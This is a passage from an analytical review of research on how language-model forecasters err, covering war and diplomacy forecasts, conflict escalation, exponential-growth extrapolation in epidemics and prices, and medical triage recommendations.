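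In three mistakes that Wang and colleagues describe, the models overestimated the chance of the event twice and underestimated it once, and none of the three shows a model exaggerating a danger. The models gave a 72% to 99% chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend, in line with industry forecasts, but it earned $43.1 million. When they could search only the web, four models gave an Indian space mission a 50% to 75% chance of launching by mid-September, two of them citing a launch window from social media, but it did not launch. With full access to the search tools, every model gave a chance of 35% or less that the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by the same date, and the Mint released one.

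Cho and Koshiyama point out that forecasting benchmarks usually report the size of errors but not their direction. The results from Metaculus, ForecastBench and Wang and colleagues don't give signed errors separately for good and bad outcomes, so they can't show whether current models have a pessimistic tilt. To test for one, the organisers, who already have the forecasts and outcomes, would need people to label each event as good, bad or neutral without seeing the forecasts. They would then compare the forecasts for good and bad events that happened equally often.

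One recent study does report errors for a clearly good outcome, although that outcome was the model's own success. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model how likely it was to settle each of 87 open mathematical conjectures. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled only nine, or about 10%. It settled only three of the eight conjectures where it estimated its chance at 80% to 89%. The error resembles people's optimism about themselves, but yes-bias could also have raised the estimates, since the question named success.

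## War and diplomacy: extreme scenarios and fixed ideas about countries

Forecasts about war should reveal any threat bias in language models, because wars are frightening and widely reported. But studies of these forecasts have found two errors that a simple bias toward alarm doesn't explain. Models sometimes consider only the most extreme version of an event and then underestimate the probability of the event as a whole. They also sometimes seem to rely on a country's reputation when predicting whether violence there will get worse.

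### Considering only the most extreme version

*Agents sometimes catastrophize*, by the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, describes the first error in agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 Anthropic model. These agents search for and read web pages before giving a probability. FutureSearch asked one agent whether the United States would carry out at least one confirmed drone strike or airstrike inside Venezuela between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The agent answered 15%.

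Its reasoning treated any strike on Venezuelan soil as close to an act of war. It gave sound reasons why the United States would not start a war: Venezuela had Russian-supplied air defences, Congress and neighbouring countries would object, and there were too few American troops nearby for an invasion. It then applied the low probability of a major attack to any strike, although even the smallest would have counted. On 24 December the CIA hit an empty dock with a drone, and nobody was hurt.

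Suppose there is a 5% chance of a major attack and a 20% chance of only a small strike. The chance of any strike is then 25%, but a forecaster who considers only the major attack will answer 5%.

The other two cases concern welcome events. In one, the agent forecast whether the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, would inspect any Iranian nuclear facility other than the Bushehr power plant in the last three months of 2025. It gave this a 7% chance. It correctly noted that Iran had suspended cooperation and abandoned its agreements, but these disputes were mainly about the enrichment sites bombed in June. About thirteen other facilities were undamaged, and the IAEA had been quietly inspecting some of them since August.

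The agent also gave a 3% chance that Israel and Lebanon would announce direct talks by the end of the year. It took "direct bilateral negotiations" to mean formal peace talks between two countries without diplomatic relations. Instead, civilian representatives of both governments met at a UN peacekeeping base, in a more modest meeting chaired by the United States. This case is less clear than the others, because the agent had read about an American push for such talks and dismissed it after one attempt failed.

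FutureSearch calls the error catastrophizing, after the human habit of expecting the worst. People who catastrophize think the worst outcome is likely, but the agent judged it unlikely and lowered its forecast. This made the Venezuela forecast less alarming. For the inspections and the talks, the agent imagined a dramatic breakthrough, and its forecasts were too pessimistic. The error therefore lowers the probability the agent assigns to the event in the question, whether good or bad, which is the opposite of yes-bias.

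Support theory predicts a similar error in people. FutureSearch's advice that users spell out the range of outcomes they have in mind is consistent with that theory.

### How often this happens

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) looked for such errors systematically. The researchers used BTF-2, a set of 1,417 questions about events in late 2025, and let the agents search only web pages saved before the outcomes were known. Expert human forecasters then reviewed 130 of the Opus agent's forecasts. About half had the worst scores, and the rest did worst compared with a more accurate system that FutureSearch had built. The second group helps separate mistakes from bad luck, because a better forecast made without knowing the outcome suggests that the error was avoidable.

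The experts found significant reasoning errors on 24 of the 130 questions, counting only errors that the agent repeated in a second run. Considering only the extreme version was one of five types of error. Liptay and colleagues don't count it separately, so it affected at most 24 of the 1,417 questions in this review, or 1.7%.

The true rate could be higher, because the experts reviewed only forecasts that had turned out badly. If the agent had reasoned the same way about a strike that never happened, its low forecast would have scored well and the experts wouldn't have reviewed it. For the same reason, the three cases can't show that the agent's forecasts were too low on average.

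The same review includes an alarming forecast that was too high. The agent gave a 72% chance that Nigerian university staff would begin a new national strike of at least a week. It relied on a union leader's threat that the next stage "will be total and there will be no going back". He had also said that the union would meet first to decide, which the agent noted during its research but left out of its final reasoning. The union reached an agreement with the government instead. FutureSearch's better system had put the chance at 30%.

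Overall, the agents seem to have overestimated the likelihood of events more than they underestimated it. Liptay and colleagues report that the calibration curves of the leading models' agents sag below the line of perfect calibration, as those of human forecasters often do. This means that events happened less often than forecast.

The better system overestimated probabilities by only about 2 percentage points on average across all topics. According to FutureSearch, its forecasts averaged 29.2%, and 27.3% of the events happened. Its designers may have reduced the bias directly, since they used recalibration, among other methods, to improve accuracy. How a forecast might fail was among the three most prominent features in 38% of the system's explanations, compared with about 10% of the Opus agent's. Considering possible failures evidently doesn't have to produce alarmist forecasts, although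 the system's fixed format for explanations may have encouraged it to mention them.

Newer models still make the related mistake of applying correct evidence to the wrong case. Wang and colleagues found this error, among others, when they tested eight models from 2026.

### Predicting escalation from a country's name

The second error appears in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026). Nemkova asked Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, both released in 2024, whether armed conflict would escalate in 22 countries, using 30 cases for each country (660 in total). A conflict counted as escalating if deaths over a 30-day period were more than 30% above the recent baseline.

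Nemkova grouped the countries by the number of English-language news articles per violent event or protest, which ranged from 0.29 in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. Seven countries with little coverage, including Myanmar, Somalia and Yemen, accounted for 210 cases. Llama predicted escalation in all of them, but it occurred in only 53 (25%). Four countries with heavy coverage (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland) accounted for 120 cases. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120, so it missed the five escalations that occurred, including the one in Israel in October 2023.

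Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories rather than forecast conflicts. However, the models received only the country's name and the dates. Without information about recent deaths, they had little basis for giving different answers for different months.

Llama's 210 "yes" answers for the little-covered conflicts are stronger evidence of bias than the five missed escalations in the heavily covered ones. Escalation occurred in about 4% of the heavily covered cases, half of which came from Belarus and Poland, where there was none. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who knew only that rate would answer "no" every time and miss the same five. A forecaster who knew only the 25% rate for the little-covered conflicts would answer "no" there too. Llama may have confused being at war with escalation, but the number of deaths can stay about the same even in a terrible war.

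### What event data changed

Nemkova compared the models with a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that estimates the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. The regression used eleven measures of recent violence, such as the number of deaths and whether they were rising, but not the country's name. Each forecaster received an F1 score, which combines the share of escalations it predicted with the share of its warnings that were correct, and runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The regression scored 0.402, Llama 0.374 and GPT-4o 0.333, the same score as predicting escalation every time.

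Nemkova then added conflict event counts for each of three earlier months to the prompts. Llama's score fell to 0.252 and GPT-4o's to 0.168.

The F1 score doesn't count correct "no" predictions, so a forecaster can score higher by issuing too many warnings. A lower F1 score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the data made the models worse in every way. How often each model predicted escalation can also be calculated from the published results, and this shows whether it gave too many warnings or too few.

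| News coverage | Cases | Escalated | Llama, name only | Llama, with event counts | GPT-4o, name only | GPT-4o, with event counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 210 | 25% | 100% | 33% | 69% | 20% |
| Medium | 330 | 22% | 64% | 29% | 39% | 25% |
| Heavy | 120 | 4% | 29% | 29% | 0% | 23% |
| All | 660 | 20% | 69% | 30% | 41% | 23% |

Given only a name, both models predicted escalation far too often. Adding event counts removed most of this excess, and GPT-4o's overall rate came close to the true one. But the counts did not make the models better at telling which conflicts would escalate, and most of their warnings came in the wrong months. Only 21% of Llama's warnings and 16% of GPT-4o's were correct, compared with an expected 20% for warnings issued at random.

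The regression had an advantage because it used deaths in the most recent period, while the models saw older counts of events. Nemkova acknowledges that the models might do better with other data. The regression also predicted escalation too often, in about 39% of cases.

*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) gave the same two models much more information, including 60 days of conflict statistics, economic indicators and the forecasts of two statistical models. In 21% of the 310 cases, which came from five countries, deaths rose above the 130% threshold in the following two weeks. When asked once, Llama caught 25 of these 65 escalations and had an F1 score of 0.278, lower than the 0.347 it would have scored by always predicting escalation. Llama caught no escalations in Myanmar, where it had predicted one every time in the other study when given only the country's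 name.

Nemkova and Indukuri also recalibrated Llama's stated confidence and got a Brier score of 0.166. A forecaster who always answered 21% would have had the same score, so Llama's confidence contained almost no useful information about which conflicts would escalate.

The best method had Llama identify why it was uncertain, for example because its sources conflicted, and then follow instructions for that problem. This raised its F1 score to 0.379, and it correctly predicted 44 escalations instead of 25. But much of the improvement came from predicting escalation more often, which Llama was already doing too much. The scores imply that it now predicted escalation in about 54% of cases, up from 37%.

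### Whether alarming news produces alarming forecasts

In Nemkova's study, GPT-4o, given only names, predicted escalation in 69% of the cases with little coverage and in none of those with heavy coverage. Llama also predicted it more often where coverage was thin. These results don't fit the simple explanation that more alarming news about a country produces more alarming forecasts.

Llama overpredicted escalation for some countries and underpredicted it for others. It predicted escalation in all 30 cases for Israel and all 30 for Ukraine, but escalation occurred only once in Israel and three times in Ukraine. It never predicted escalation in Lebanon, where escalation occurred eight times. Llama may have relied on an outdated or oversimplified idea of which countries are at war.

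Alarming news could still have contributed. Nemkova measured articles per conflict event, not the amount of alarming text in the models' training data. Ukraine had the most articles of any country, about 1.1 million, but fell into the middle group on this measure because it also had the most conflict events. Countries such as the Central African Republic may also appear in English-language news mainly when there is violence, while articles about Israel cover business and science too. A model could then associate the less-covered country more closely with war, even if its training data contained fewer alarming articles about that country. Nemkova could not test this without access to the training data.

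A more informative method is to give models news articles and see how their forecasts change. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) did this with Polymarket questions about whether Russia would capture particular territory in Ukraine. Without news, the models leaned toward capture by an average of 2.0 percentage points. English-language news made their forecasts less accurate, which the study attributes to coverage that overstates the success of attacks.

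This gives some support to the simple account, at least for the effect of news that a model reads just before it forecasts. But the skew was small and accounted for only 2% to 9% of the models' total error. Most of the study's measurements compare the models with Polymarket's prices, which were themselves 3.5 points too high compared with what happened, so the models' true overestimates were probably larger than the reported ones.

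People who traded on these questions also overestimated Russian advances, so the skew isn't unique to language models. It may not come from fear either, since only 3 of the 65 markets about territory resolved yes, and pulling forecasts toward 50% makes them too high for events this rare. Overestimating Russian advances also isn't clearly pessimistic, because an advance is bad news for Ukrainians but good news for the Russian government. Testing for pessimism would require matching questions about Ukraine recapturing territory.

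### Forecasts during a war the models had not seen

Past wars are hard to use as tests because a model's training data may include how they ended. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, avoided this problem by studying the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, after the models' training data ended. They chose 11 turning points from 27 February to 6 March and wrote 42 questions about what would happen next. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, received news articles collected up to each point and gave probabilities.

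The day before the strikes began, the models estimated the chance of direct American strikes on Iran at between 75% and 90%. These high estimates were warranted, and the reasons given for them were sensible. One reason, which appeared in several models' answers, was that the United States had moved so many forces into the region that it could hardly withdraw them without a major concession.

However, the models also gave high probabilities, between 36% and 65%, to the more reassuring possibility that the United States might put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. GPT-5.4 gave strikes a 75% chance and the peaceful course a 60% chance, which adds up to 135%. The totals for the five models ranged from 126% to 140%. Both outcomes can happen, because a government can try diplomacy first and attack later, but yes-bias would also produce totals this high.

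Other answers were too alarming. After strikes damaged the Natanz nuclear site, the models gave a 66% to 95% chance that Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments. Iran had not withdrawn by mid-March, when the study was written. Gemini 3.1 Flash wrote that a government fighting for survival would see the treaty as a liability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that a formal withdrawal was unlikely but still put the chance at 66%, the lowest figure, perhaps because its estimate covered more than formal withdrawal.

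The models also gave a 3% to 15% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in the conflict. We can't tell from one war without a nuclear attack whether these estimates were too high. But the fivefold difference matters to anyone planning for such a risk, and it shows that the models did not all rate the war as equally dangerous.

Li and colleagues scored each forecast by how close it was to the outcome, with 1 meaning a perfect forecast. The average was 0.72, compared with 0.50 for always answering 50%. However, forecasters can raise their expected score by exaggerating their confidence. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.58, while one who says 100% can expect 0.70.

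The choice of questions also favours pessimistic forecasts. Li and colleagues selected the turning points while the war was spreading, and most of the questions ask whether something will get worse. A model that always predicted escalation would have done well on many of them, so a good score doesn't rule out pessimism. The results might be very different for crises that ended quietly.

Some of the forecasts may also have benefited from later news. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer to a question dated 28 February mentions that Mojtaba Khamenei had become Iran's supreme leader, which the study's timeline dates to 3 March. News sites often update articles after publishing them, which could explain this. The forecasts from before the war seem less affected, since the models still described the nuclear talks as under way and gave diplomacy a substantial chance.

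The models were more hopeful about how the war would end. Before the strikes, all five expected a fairly quick settlement. By 6 March they expected heavy fighting to last roughly another four to eight weeks, with a lasting political settlement months or years away. None of them ever predicted a world war in the traditional sense, with major nuclear powers fighting each other directly. Their forecasts became gloomier as the news got worse, but a well-calibrated forecaster's would have too.

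## Epidemics, prices and other growth curves: forecasts that run too high

Most of the forecasts discussed so far were probabilities of events, but people who plan hospital wards or budgets also need forecasts of quantities, such as how many people will be ill in four months. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable language models made worse long-range forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster and may then reverse, because the upper end of their forecasts rose too far. This error looks like alarm when the forecast is about an epidemic, but the models also made it about house prices, where it looks like excessive optimism.

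### A forecast made of five numbers

Merrill and colleagues asked each model for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of a future quantity. If the 90th percentile is 1,000 cases, the forecast gives a 90% chance of 1,000 cases or fewer.

The pinball loss measures the error in one percentile. Let τ be the percentile as a fraction (0.9 for the 90th), q the forecast and y the outcome. Then

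loss = τ(y − q) if the outcome is at or above the forecast

loss = (1 − τ)(q − y) if the outcome is below the forecast

The loss for a 90th-percentile forecast is 0.9 for each case it falls below the outcome and 0.1 for each case it is above. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding the forecast. At that point, raising the forecast by one case has a 10% chance of reducing the loss by 0.9 and a 90% chance of increasing it by 0.1, so the expected loss stays the same.

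Suppose two forecasters estimate how many people in a state will catch measles in a given week four months from now, and the actual number is 300.

| Percentile | Forecast A | Loss for A | Forecast B | Loss for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 25th | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 50th | 200 | 50 | 400 | 50 |
| 75th | 400 | 25 | 2,000 | 425 |
| 90th | 1,000 | 70 | 40,000 | 3,970 |
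| Average loss | | 44 | | 904 |

The two forecasts agree at the low end, and their medians are equally far from the outcome. But B's average loss is about 20 times A's, and nearly 90% of B's loss comes from its 90th percentile.

A yes-or-no question can hide this error completely. If the question had been only whether cases would exceed 200, A's percentiles would imply a 50% chance and B's a 67% chance (assuming probability is spread evenly between adjacent percentiles). Cases did exceed 200, so B gets the better Brier score, 0.11 against 0.25, and its figure of 40,000 has no effect on that score.

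The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers every threshold at once. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

where 1[z ≥ y] is 1 for thresholds at or above the outcome and 0 for thresholds below it. The squared term is the Brier score for the question of whether the outcome will be at most z, and the integral adds up these scores over all values of z. B gives a 22% chance of more than 10,000 cases, which adds only 0.05 at that threshold. But there are similar penalties at all 38,000 thresholds between 2,000 and 40,000, and together they add about 1,235 to B's CRPS. A's CRPS, counted between its 10th and 90th percentiles, is only about 77.

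### Strategy games and simulated epidemics

Merrill and colleagues first found the effect in a computer game, using a test described in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026). The game is Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations build cities, make discoveries and fight wars. A model reads a report on one game up to turn 60, then forecasts quantities such as a civilization's gold at seven points from turn 90 to turn 270. In one game, the gold of a civilization called Komi had grown from 50 to 261, with the largest gain in the last five turns. The researchers then reveal how the game continued, which cannot have been in any model's training data.

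Merrill and colleagues ranked 28 models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and compared this ranking with the models' accuracy, measured by CRPS. The rank correlation ranges from +1, if more capable models are always more accurate, to −1, if they are always less accurate. It fell from +0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead, the shortest range, to −0.42 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02) for forecasts 210 turns ahead, the longest.

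The change came from the upper end of the forecasts. For the four quantities that often shrink (gold, territory, population and number of cities), the correlation between capability and the accuracy of the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 to −0.57, while the correlation for the 10th percentile barely changed. The more capable models widened their ranges upward.

Such growth seldom lasted in the game. In 91% of cases, a civilization's gold ended up more than 40% below its peak. By the last two forecast points, about half of these outcomes were below the stated 10th percentile, compared with the 10% expected from well-calibrated forecasts.

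The other two quantities were the number of technologies, which can't fall, and the overall score, which rarely declines for long. More capable models forecast these slightly more accurately, even at the longest range. Merrill and colleagues initially put the probability of such a neat split at 1 in 64, but withdraw this figure in an appendix because forecasts about the same games are not independent. Gold was the only one of the six quantities whose correlation was statistically significant individually. The 95% interval above accounts for chance in which models were selected but not in which games were, and Lee and colleagues list only 11 games.

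A game contains wars, treaties and other things that could mislead a forecaster, so Merrill and colleagues also tested the growth curve by itself. They simulated 50 epidemics with a standard model that divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. At the start, each infected person passes the disease to an average of 1.5 to 4 others. Between day 70 and day 149, a public health measure cuts transmission by 30% to 70%. The language models saw 60 days of rising numbers, without any indication of what they measured, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy.

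For comparison, Merrill and colleagues used series that grew by a steady amount and then crashed in the same way. The correlation was +0.61 for these series and +0.70 for a version that never recovered from the drop, so a crash alone does not reverse the usual advantage of more capable models. Continuing a steady trend for too long produces a limited error, whereas ten extra doublings multiply a forecast by 1,024. The researchers did not test accelerating growth that never turns, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the same models would gain by following the curve when growth continues.

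### Real epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation

Merrill and colleagues then gave the models real data, again as unlabelled numbers. The COVID-19 series covered 60 days of cases in each of 60 countries. The house price series ended in December 2005, shortly before the American housing crash, and the models forecast what prices would be three years later. The hyperinflation series covered consumer prices in 12 episodes, and the models forecast prices one to four years ahead.

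| Series | For the people concerned, growth is | Correlation of capability with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases | Bad | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas | Good for owners | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in hyperinflations | Bad | −0.59 |
| Measles cases, 16 weeks ahead | Bad | −0.42 |
| Influenza, modern US surveillance | Bad | +0.14 |

The researchers chose the first three sets because their growth trends had broken. Any forecaster who extended those trends was bound to do badly, so the results can't show how often models would fail in ordinary use. The questions about the Iran war had the opposite problem, since they favoured forecasters who expected things to get worse.

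The measles data, a fairer test, cover 1,339 combinations of state and season from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine. The researchers left out only small outbreaks and incomplete records. The models saw 12 weeks of cases from late summer onward. The correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead, but it had fallen to zero by about eight weeks and was −0.42 at 16 weeks. The 16-week result depends heavily on three similar models from Mistral, which had middling capability but forecast unusually well. Without them, the correlation is −0.20, which could easily be due to chance.

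Even at short range, a language model can forecast better than other language models and still not be useful. In *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs*, Makkuni and Joshi (2026) had a language model forecast COVID-19 hospitalisations one week ahead in 60 Pennsylvania counties. The model followed the broad trends but did not consistently beat simple methods, such as repeating the latest figure.

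Influenza was a check on whether disease data in general cause the problem. It grows less explosively than measles, and even in the most explosive historical flu epidemics the typical overshoot was only threefold. The correlation of +0.14 is consistent with the problem requiring very fast growth, but it is close enough to zero that a weak effect in either direction remains possible, and the test on historical flu epidemics included only seven models.

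### How often the forecasts were too high

Most of the measles forecasts underestimated how far the disease would spread by late winter. If the models had been calibrated, 90% of the outcomes would have been below their 90th percentiles and 50% below their medians. At 16 weeks, the averages across models were only 21% and 10%. But some overestimates were enormous. Three models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, had an average CRPS of more than 100,000 cases, compared with roughly 400 for the three Mistral models.

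The more capable models were better calibrated at the 90th percentile. They set it higher, so the share of outcomes below it was closer to 90%. They did worse on CRPS because their overestimates were larger. Whether that makes them worse forecasters depends on how much harm a huge overestimate does compared with several modest underestimates.

CRPS can also penalize overestimates much more than underestimates, because it measures errors in cases and the number of cases can't fall below zero. If the outcome is 300 cases, a forecast can be at most 300 too low, but it can be too high by any amount. On a logarithmic scale, which measures errors as ratios, forecasts of 2 and 40,000 are about equally wrong, but measured in cases, the second error is more than 130 times as large. Even if a model were equally likely to forecast ten times too many cases or ten times too few, its average CRPS would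 come mainly from the overestimates.

In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models 1,000 questions drawn from news articles, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The models gave ranges that should contain the outcome 90% of the time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, captured 79.1% of the outcomes. Newer models generally captured more than their predecessors, though GPT-5.1 did better than the later GPT-5.4 on the logarithmic score, which keeps questions about very large quantities from dominating the results. The models did worst on the largest quantities, and most captured fewer than 65% of the outcomes above 100,000. The ranges were too narrow, which shows overconfidence but not necessarily alarm. A model's upper percentiles can also be too low, as GPT-4o's were for monthly stock returns.

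Merrill and colleagues found that yes-or-no scoring reversed the relationship between capability and accuracy. They converted the percentile forecasts from the strategy games into probabilities that a quantity would exceed its median outcome. For the four quantities that often shrink, the same forecasts gave a correlation between capability and accuracy of +0.50 by Brier score and −0.51 by CRPS. They therefore recommend using CRPS or checking yes-or-no questions at high thresholds.

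The measles results suggest that the second remedy needs very high thresholds. Even at a threshold that only a tenth of the outcomes exceeded, the more capable models had better Brier scores. Good results on yes-or-no questions, including those on ForecastBench, therefore don't rule out extreme overestimates of quantities.

### Following the trend

If a threat bias caused the high forecasts, they should depend on what is growing. But in Merrill and colleagues' main tests with real data and simulated epidemics, the numbers had no labels, so nothing indicated a threat. The result was at least as strong for house prices as for diseases, although rising prices benefit owners. In the strategy games, the clearest case of forecasts running too high was a civilization's gold. The pattern fits a model that detects accelerating growth and continues it, whatever the quantity.

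Labels mostly helped the models predict epidemics, though they should make a fearful forecaster worse. When the researchers named the country and the start date of the COVID-19 series, the correlation rose from about −0.5 to +0.39. For measles, adding one sentence saying that the numbers described a communicable disease raised the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. Naming the city also removed the reversal for house prices. These correlations compare models with one another and don't give the size or direction of the average error. Still, a strong threat bias, especially in the more capable models, should have lowered them.

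The COVID-19 label may also have helped because a model given the country and date may reproduce the epidemic's actual course from its training data. A general warning that "the current trend may or may not continue" made no clear difference for COVID-19 or hyperinflation, but it reduced the effect for house prices.

Telling the models what kind of data they had did not improve their hyperinflation forecasts at all, even though they could identify the crises. Merrill and colleagues asked four models what had been happening in each country's economy, and 46 of the 48 answers were correct. When told what kind of data it had, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its forecast for Brazil that a currency reform could stabilise prices. It then wrote "But following the trend..." and gave a median forecast about seven million times the actual outcome.

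Statistical models that aren't trained on human writing can make a similar mistake. In *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025) adjusted three common methods that extend past data. Because an epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect, they multiplied each forecast by a factor that shrinks as predicted cases add up. This reduced the average error in forecasts of hospital admissions by about 21% for the first Omicron wave of COVID-19 and by about 25% for the largest influenza wave in the data. The improvement was concentrated around the peaks, where a method that only continues the curve is most likely to go wrong.

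Stock forecasts show that models extend downward trends too. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave Qwen3-32B the past 12 monthly returns of large American companies, without names or dates, and asked it to forecast the next one. If the latest month's return was 10 percentage points higher, the forecast was about 3.9 points higher on average. A lower return reduced the forecast in the same way, so forecasts were more pessimistic after a bad month and more optimistic after a good one. The stocks' actual returns tended to reverse direction.

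Gao and colleagues think the habit comes partly from financial journalism and analysts' reports, which often assume that recent performance will continue. They did not test a base model or vary the training text. In an experiment with random number series, they found that Qwen overreacted to recent changes most when those changes were purely temporary, as people had.

More capable models don't always extrapolate more. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024 on the same kind of random series. Smaller models such as Claude 3 Haiku overestimated how long the effects of past changes would last, while larger ones such as Claude 3 Opus were about right. These series fluctuate around a stable level, so continuing a trend can't produce the rapidly growing errors that it does in an epidemic.

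Longer reasoning did not seem to help in the limited tests available, although it gives a model time to consider how growth could end. Merrill and colleagues kept reasoning to a minimum in nearly all models for the simulated epidemics and the real data. In the strategy games, 11 models reasoned as they normally would, and among these the correlation at the longest range was −0.56, stronger than the −0.42 for all 28. With only 11 models, that correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The researchers also repeated part of the measles test with reasoning switched on for three of the most capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and the scores at 16 and 20 weeks hardly changed.

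The researchers mostly observed capability rather than controlling it, so other differences between models could contribute to the effect. But it also appears among ten models from OpenAI alone, where the correlation for the four shrinking quantities was −0.80. Within the Llama 3.1 family, both larger size and post-training made the error worse. The newest model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, so the results may not hold for the much stronger models released since.

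### People usually underestimate exponential growth

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people extrapolate such curves. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) showed Dutch students series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 and asked what the value would be after the same number of years again. The correct answer for this series is about 8,100, but the formula that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to the students' answers gives about 440. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that in a 1975 experiment, two-thirds of the answers were less than a tenth of the correct value.

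In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) criticises the 1975 experiment as flawed research, but studies since 1975 have found errors in the same direction. In *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), participants who were told that infections were growing by 26% a day gave a median forecast of 15,000 cases; the correct figure was 999,253. When the same growth was described as cases doubling every three days, the median was 256,000. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) found that people extended straight lines precisely and with little bias, so the difficulty is specific to curves.

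People made the same mistake about a danger they were living through. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of the previous five days. They report in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020) that participants underestimated the growth by 45.7%, guessing too many cases for the first three days and too few for the last two. In another experiment, the researchers told all participants that cases were doubling every three days and asked them to forecast the number 15 days later. Those who worked it out in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who answered directly.

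Knowing about the bias doesn't prevent it. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports that 83% to 91% of participants expected others to underestimate the number of cases, but they underestimated it themselves. The models that had information about hyperinflation but didn't account for how it ends made a comparable mistake in the opposite direction by overestimating growth.

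However, the human experiments and Merrill and colleagues' tests measure slightly different skills. Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to assume that growth "goes on uninhibited", so the right answer was to continue the curve. In Merrill and colleagues' series, growth often stopped, and forecasters had to allow for that. Someone who always underestimates exponential growth would fail the first test but might do well on the second by accident.

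The models' huge overestimates are therefore unlikely to come from ordinary people's intuitions about growth. The typical measles forecast, which was too low, looks more like a human error. Models may have learned to continue curves from mathematics and financial writing, but nobody has traced the error to particular training text. There is also no good human benchmark for these tasks. Lee and colleagues gave ten people some of the strategy-game questions, and their combined forecasts were only about as accurate as giving every possible answer the same probability.

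## Medical, security and everyday risk assessments

People who ask about a symptom, a cyberattack or a dangerous hobby usually want to know how likely harm is and what to do. A model's advice depends on its probability estimate and on how it weighs missing a real danger against raising a false alarm.

### When caution is correct

Suppose a patient has a probability *p* of a serious illness, and a model must advise going to hospital or staying home. Staying home has an expected cost of *p* × C(miss), where C(miss) is the harm that follows if the patient is ill. Going has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm), where C(false alarm) is the cost of an unnecessary visit. Going is the better choice when the first cost is larger than the second, which happens when

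*p* > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If missing an illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the risk threshold for sending a patient to hospital is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. A model that sends everyone with a 12% risk to hospital is therefore right, even though 88% of those patients do not have the illness.

A cautious recommendation is not evidence that a model has overestimated the probability. For example, if a patient's true risk is 6%, one model might estimate it correctly but recommend hospital for any risk above 5%, because it treats a miss as nineteen times as bad as a false alarm. Another might overestimate the risk at 12% and also recommend hospital, using a threshold of 10%. Only a separate question about the probability can distinguish the two models, as in the earlier study of patients with bleeding around the brain.

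False alarms also harm people other than the patient. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* notes that they divert scarce resources to people who are less ill and worsen crowding, which is associated with worse outcomes. Taking these harms into account raises the threshold for sounding an alarm.

Studies of triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, usually compare a model's recommendation with the level of urgency that doctors chose. Over-triage means the model recommended more urgent care than the doctors did, and under-triage means it recommended less. The doctors' choices already reflect that missing a serious illness is worse than an unnecessary hospital visit, since medical guidelines send many people to hospital who would have recovered at home. Over-triage therefore shows that a model was more cautious than doctors, but not whether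 it misjudged the probability of serious illness.

### Emergency triage with written cases

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a tool that gives the public health advice. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave it 60 vignettes (short written cases) in 16 variants each, 960 prompts in all. It had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had agreed on a single correct level for half of the vignettes, with these results:

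| Correct level | Answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

The tool recommended too much care for 64.8% of the mildest cases and too little for 51.6% of the emergencies. Both errors move toward the middle of the scale, which resembles compression toward 50%. Errors at the ends can only go in that direction, so any unreliable model would show something similar. But random errors would also have affected the middle levels, where the tool did best.

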